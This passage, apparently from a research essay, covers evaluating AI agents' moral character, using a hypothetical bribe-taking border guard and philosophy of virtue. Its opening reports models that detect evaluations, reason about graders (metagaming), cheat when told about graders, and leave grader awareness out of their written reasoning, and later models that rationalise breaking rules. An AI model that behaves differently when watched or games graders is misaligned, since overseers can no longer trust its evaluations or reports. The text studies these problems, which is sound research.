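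Something like this may have happened with o3. When the team put the conflict in the prompt, the gap in the grader's favour did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, and on many comparisons it shrank. The late checkpoint also reasoned more about how the task was being assessed. However, it was generally less responsive to instructions in its prompt, which could also explain the result without recognition. The size of the gap also depended on which part of the prompt contained the conflict, and models often ignored the conflict unless the prompt told them to consider it.

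The disagreement between the two methods doesn't by itself show which is right. The version with prompts also passed its check, correctly identifying models instructed to favour one authority. One of the team's reasons for distrusting it on o3 was that it didn't show the increase they expected. The better argument for implanted beliefs is that the model receives an ordinary task, with no mention of a conflict that could reveal that it is being tested.

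Models increasingly look for such cues. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In their post for OpenAI, they report that this reasoning increased during parts of the training of o3 and newer models, in capability tests and games as well as alignment tests. A model that metagames is not necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may work out what the grader rewards and then ignore it.

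Implanted beliefs could fail in the same way if a model noticed that they were false. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 responses for signs of this and read the most suspicious ones. They found only one response that showed any, in which one of the cheating models wrote that the information about graders might be a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down, and models can think about graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

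## What an explanation can show about moral character

Suppose researchers have fully explained why an artificial border guard refuses bribes. They know which inputs its refusals depend on and how training produced that dependence, and their explanation has passed every test. People who accept the explanation can still disagree about whether the guard is honest, because they disagree about what honesty requires.

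### The right act for the right reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics, an honest person treats "That would be a lie" as a strong, though not always decisive, reason against saying something. Her honesty also affects whom she works with, how she brings up her children and whether stories about clever swindlers amuse her. A guard that refused every bribe for the right reason would still have only one of the many tendencies that make up honesty.

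Ordinary moral judgment also depends on reasons. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that people think worse of someone who volunteers for selfish reasons than of someone who doesn't volunteer at all.

Followers of Aristotle also distinguish full virtue from strength of will. A fully virtuous person does the right thing without a struggle, while a strong-willed one has to overcome temptation. Whether the struggle is admirable depends on its source. Returning a dropped purse is especially admirable in someone very poor, but not in someone who finds it hard only because she likes to keep what isn't hers.

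Researchers could look for the same difference in a guard that refuses a bribe even though the money is worth 4 points to it. If that value falls to zero once the guard has enough savings to feed its family, then its circumstances make refusing difficult. If the money is worth 4 points however rich the guard is, the difficulty comes from what the guard values.

### Four conditions for a virtue

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, quote four conditions from a longer list by the philosopher Mark Alfano. They offer them as a reason to build virtuous machines, which people might find easier to understand and work with, and not as a test of virtue. The conditions can serve as a test, though, and the methods for studying agents can measure them to different degrees:

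| Condition | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Other things being equal, someone who has the virtue now will have it later | Repeat the same tests after further training |
| Consistency | Someone whose virtue responds to a certain reason responds to it in most contexts | Keep the reason fixed and vary the context, then do the opposite |
| Explanatory power | Mentioning the virtue sometimes helps to explain conduct | Check whether one cause lies behind several kinds of act |
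| Predictive power | A high-fidelity virtue allows nearly certain predictions, and a low-fidelity one allows weak predictions | Predict choices in new situations and count the errors |

(A high-fidelity virtue is one that demands near-perfect conduct. The term has nothing to do with the fidelity of a surrogate model.)

An agent that has stopped learning is trivially stable, because its table of actions is fixed. Stability becomes a real requirement when training continues, but then the phrase "other things being equal" is hard to apply. If a guard becomes corrupt after a month of rewards for taking bribes, it is debatable whether other things were equal.

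Predictive power is the easiest to measure, but a high average score can hide errors about the rare acts that matter most, as it can with surrogate models.

Explanatory power is the hardest to show. If a list of rules already predicts every choice, calling the guard honest can't improve the predictions. The label might still explain something if the guard also admits its mistakes and reports thefts by colleagues. Researchers could ablate whatever drives the refusals and see whether the other two habits weaken. If they do, the three have a common cause, and "honesty" might be a reasonable name for it.

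None of the four conditions requires the trait to be good. A guard that takes every bribe above 95 credits, and no others, could meet all of them. Measurements can therefore establish that an agent has a disposition, but calling it a virtue also requires a moral judgment.

Govindarajulu and colleagues' own proposal is that machines should learn traits from agents they admire. An agent admires another's action if it believes that the action's total utility is positive:

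$$\nu(e,t) = \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Bigl(\sum_{f \in e_I}\mu(f,y) - \sum_{f \in e_T}\mu(f,y)\Bigr)$$

Here $e_I$ is the set of conditions that the action $e$ brings about, $e_T$ is the set that it ends, $\mu(f,y)$ is the utility of condition $f$ at time $y$, and $H$ is how far ahead the agent looks. The formula doesn't include the agent's reason for acting. An observer using it would admire a refusal out of fear as much as a refusal out of honesty if the consequences were the same. Stenseke (2021) objects in *Artificial virtuous agents* that this model draws more on consequentialism than on virtue ethics.

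### From a cause to a reason

Vishwanath and colleagues grant that their border guard would have no concept of family, compassion or food, but say it doesn't need any. They want to define artificial virtues separately for each application and deliberately leave consciousness aside.

To see what the word "compassion" adds to an explanation, suppose one of the guard's inputs is a hunger level from 0 to 10. The guard loses 2 points for buying food and 10 if a relative dies. At a hunger level of 8, there is a 40% chance that a relative will die the next day unless the guard buys food. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring later days, not buying food is worth −0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = −3.6, which is worse than the −2 for buying it. The guard therefore buys food, and a faithful explanation is that it does so because the hunger level is 8.

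If we renamed the hunger level "engine temperature", the food "coolant" and the death "a breakdown", the numbers, training and choices would all stay the same. But nobody would call the agent compassionate, so the compassion seems to have been only in the labels.

A defender of the guard can reply that a brain state has no label either. What makes it a thought about hunger may be its connection with hungry people. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a theory of this kind by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them. This requires three things:

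1. A state of the bird's visual system goes along with the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes along with red pellets.

The state then causes the pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief that red pellets are there. By the same standard, a guard that worked in a real household and had a sensor that detected hunger could have a state about hunger. In the simulation, no one is hungry, and the state is only about a variable in a program. The renaming argument therefore works better against the simulated guard than against one that deals with real people.

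Butlin thinks that Dretske's theory sets the bar for agency too low, because a program that learns to label photographs of pandas also meets the three conditions. He adds that an agent must learn to do things because of what they make possible later. The guard meets this condition, since buying food earns it nothing at the time. But having a goal may not be enough for acting on a reason. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that we may reasonably say a learner acts for reasons when it uses a model of its environment to look ahead. A guard that only compares stored Q-values doesn't look ahead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) holds that even agents of this simpler kind can have intent.

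Even if the guard buys food because a relative is hungry, this may not be compassion. Suppose that the risk of death at a hunger level of 3 is 5%. Not buying food then loses the guard only 0.45 points on average, which is less than the price of the food, so it lets its relatives go hungry. A compassionate person would mind hunger even when it wasn't fatal. Saying that the guard "acted from compassion" therefore describes its inputs accurately but wrongly predicts that it would relieve such hunger. It would be more accurate to say that the guard buys food when the expected loss from a relative's death is greater than the price.

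If a more sophisticated guard also relieved mild hunger, comforted frightened travellers and helped strangers to its own disadvantage, the word would summarise its conduct well and help predict more of it. Whether the guard felt anything would remain an open question that no account of its inputs could answer.

### Machines that cannot act for reasons

Some philosophers think that machines of the present kind can't act for reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015 about autonomous weapons. According to Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), they object to using such weapons even if the weapons' moral decisions are as good as people's, because the weapons can't make those decisions for the right reasons.

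On one account that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use, treating a fact as a reason for an act requires something like a belief that the fact counts in favour of the act. They hold that machines have no such attitudes. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral considerations behind them. Most people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to fight. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that this objection could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

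Simpson considers the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) instead points out that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, so a machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. The paper accepts the argument's claim about machines and disputes only what follows for their use.

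The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a practical way to narrow the gap, which is to make military robots able to understand blame and respond to it, since they will make mistakes. Suppose one guard stops taking bribes after a thousand fines. Another stops after a traveller explains whom the bribes harm, and then stops accepting gifts too. The second guard is at least doing something that people do when they respond to reasons. A sceptic can still say that the guard only processes the explanation as another input, but would then have to say what people do with an explanation that the guard does not.

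### Is reliable conduct enough?

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. The theory is about moral status, or what people owe to robots, and not about whether robots are virtuous. It holds that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that has moral status, people should grant it the same status. Danaher doesn't deny that inner states such as pain matter, but he argues that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of them, and that it is sufficient.

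The argument extends to character. People call their friends honest without inspecting their brains, so it seems unfair to demand more of a guard that has behaved as an honest officer would in every situation anyone could devise. Danaher also counts the brain's observable workings as behaviour, so a behaviourist could presumably use evidence from inside a network too.

According to *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), ethical behaviourism is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation. That inference depends on whether there is a rival explanation, and for machines there often is. A language model that has learned to imitate honest people's writing will sound honest whether or not it has any commitment to honesty.

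The risks of error also differ. Someone who overestimates a robot's moral status may be needlessly kind to it, but overestimating its honesty may lead them to trust it with money when they shouldn't.

Conduct can also fail to reveal an agent's reasons, because different rewards can produce the same choices. If one guard refuses bribes out of fear and another out of conscience, and no test can tell them apart, a behaviourist has to judge them the same. An Aristotelian would say that at most one of them is honest, and that nobody knows which.

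Functionalists take a middle position. Stenseke treats virtues as dispositions that play a certain role in how an agent works. The right virtues depend on the agent's job, so a care robot and a self-driving car need different ones. On this view, an artificial lifeguard saves a swimmer because it is courageous, without having to deliberate. Stenseke thinks that human-like rationality, autonomy and consciousness cannot be built yet and might be wrong to build, but that simpler mechanisms can serve some of the same functions. For example, a reward can take the place of a preference without any experience of suffering.

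On this view, an agent's inner workings matter even if the agent feels nothing. A state that makes a guard refuse a bribe whenever the rules forbid it has a different role from one that makes the guard refuse whenever an inspector is near. It is hard to decide how much of a virtue's role a state must fill. In Stenseke's later simulation, courage was a single number that determined which rescues an agent attempted. The number was not connected to fear or to any judgment about what is worth dying for. Stenseke accepts this kind of loss, and says that artificial virtue is feasible only if we give up on capturing the full depth of human virtue.

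Empirical evidence can partly settle how much of a moral trait's role a state fills. Suppose researchers find a feature that stops a language model from lying. If the feature also makes the model object to other people's lies and prefer honest partners, it fills much more of the role of honesty than a feature that only blocks false statements.

### Whether people have stable characters

All these positions take it for granted that people sometimes have virtues for machines to match. Situationists doubt that many do. Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, argues that behaviour is extraordinarily sensitive to circumstance, and relies on experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes:

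- Of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth, 88% helped to pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. (Attempts to replicate this result ran into problems.)
- When people heard a woman fall and scream in the next room, 70% of those who were alone tried to help. Only 7% did so when they were with a stranger who didn't react.
- On the orders of an experimenter, 65% of people gave what they believed were lethal electric shocks.

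Doris concludes that most people lack broad traits such as compassion, which should show in very different situations. He accepts that they have narrower traits, such as moderation when eating at home. If he is right, it is unreasonable to deny that a machine has a character just because its conduct varies with the situation.

Defenders of virtue have several answers. Aristotle already thought that virtue was rare, so we should expect most people to fail these tests. Some of the experiments may also be misleading. In security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, although most individual bystanders did not. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that character is a person's whole set of motivations. On this view, someone may look inconsistent to an observer but act consistently with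 their own goals and values.

The philosopher Upton states situationism as a claim about evidence, that a person's situation predicts and explains behaviour better than character traits do. Researchers can check this directly for artificial agents. Suppose that two guards refuse bribes at these rates:

| | Inspector present | Inspector absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 95% | 15% |
| Guard B | 85% | 5% |

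Knowing which guard is on duty changes the expected rate of refusing bribes by 10 percentage points, while knowing whether an inspector is there changes it by 80. Both guards have the narrow trait of refusing bribes in front of inspectors. Neither is honest in any wider sense, even though many people would do no better, which is a reason to be modest about people.

Machines also allow a better test than the human experiments did. In the phone-booth study, some people found a dime and others didn't, so the results can't show how any one person would have acted in the other condition. Researchers can put copies of one artificial agent in both conditions. They can also vary details with no moral importance, such as the colour of a traveller's coat. If a guard's honesty depends on the coat's colour, the experiment would show, in an individual agent, the fault that situationists attribute to people.

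### When the agent can state its reasons

Unlike the small agent, a language model in the guard's job can explain what a family is, infer that a hungry child needs food and discuss whether bribery is ever justified. The complaint that the agent lacks the concept is therefore much weaker. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the concept to make its choice or only to explain it.

Mao and colleagues point out that human volunteers may be dishonest about their motives or may not know them. Language models pose a further problem because they learned from vast numbers of human explanations and can produce a plausible one for almost any choice, whatever caused it. For example, if the correct option comes first in every worked example in a prompt, a model may begin to favour the first option. It may then justify its answer with arguments about the question, without mentioning the order.

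Written reasoning seems to affect only some of a model's choices. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, most of the model's decisions stayed the same without its written reasoning. That reasoning could still have been accurate, since the model might have weighed the same considerations before it wrote anything.

Reasoning can also leave out a consideration, as when Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of being aware of a grader but didn't mention this in its reasoning. It can also be a rationalisation, as when Khursheed and colleagues' models argued that their rules didn't apply. In that case the stated reason may have contributed to the answer, but the reward explains why the model accepted such a weak argument.

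Researchers do best to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If the guard writes "I refused because the rules forbid bribes", they can change the rules to allow small gifts and see whether it accepts one. They can then restore the rules and remove the inspector, whom the guard didn't mention. If the guard accepts a gift only when the rules allow it, its explanation has passed the test. If it accepts only when the inspector is gone, the explanation was false. These tests show whether the guard responds to the reason it gives, but not whether it cares about the rules for their own sake or follows them because doing so has always been rewarded.

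### Judging the agent, its reward and its designers

Even a guard that takes bribes for plainly bad reasons may not deserve blame. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no reinforcement learning agent can be truly responsible for what it does. Suppose an agent's reward favours cheese over grapes. It may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward is the standard that guides its learning. In the same way, an agent with a bad reward can't knowingly and competently choose to do good.

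Sripada considers several ways such an agent might still be responsible. Random choices would make it less predictable but no more responsible. A second reward for choosing between rewards would also have to come from somewhere. An agent that is very good at moral reasoning still won't be motivated by its conclusions if it is rewarded for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. The argument would also apply to people if they are reinforcement learners, which Sripada regards as an open question.

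The argument depends on the assumption that an agent's reward is its aim, which is doubtful for many trained agents. Their settled behavior often differs from what would earn the most reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner even kept helping after its caregiver stopped rewarding it. Blame is also separate from character. Someone whose upbringing made them cruel may not be to blame for it, but they are still cruel, and others have reason to be careful around them.

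The guard that takes every bribe above 95 credits shows why it helps to separate these judgments. As an agent, it has a corrupt disposition, whether or not anyone can blame it. Its training objective was badly designed, because it allowed the guard to accept 5% of bribes without specifying which ones. Whether the designers are at fault depends on what they could have foreseen, and they could have foreseen this with a few lines of algebra. Whether the guard is fit for use depends on where it will work. At a crossing where no traveller can offer more than 50 credits, it would never take a bribe, and it might do the job better than a virtuous officer who makes mistakes when tired.
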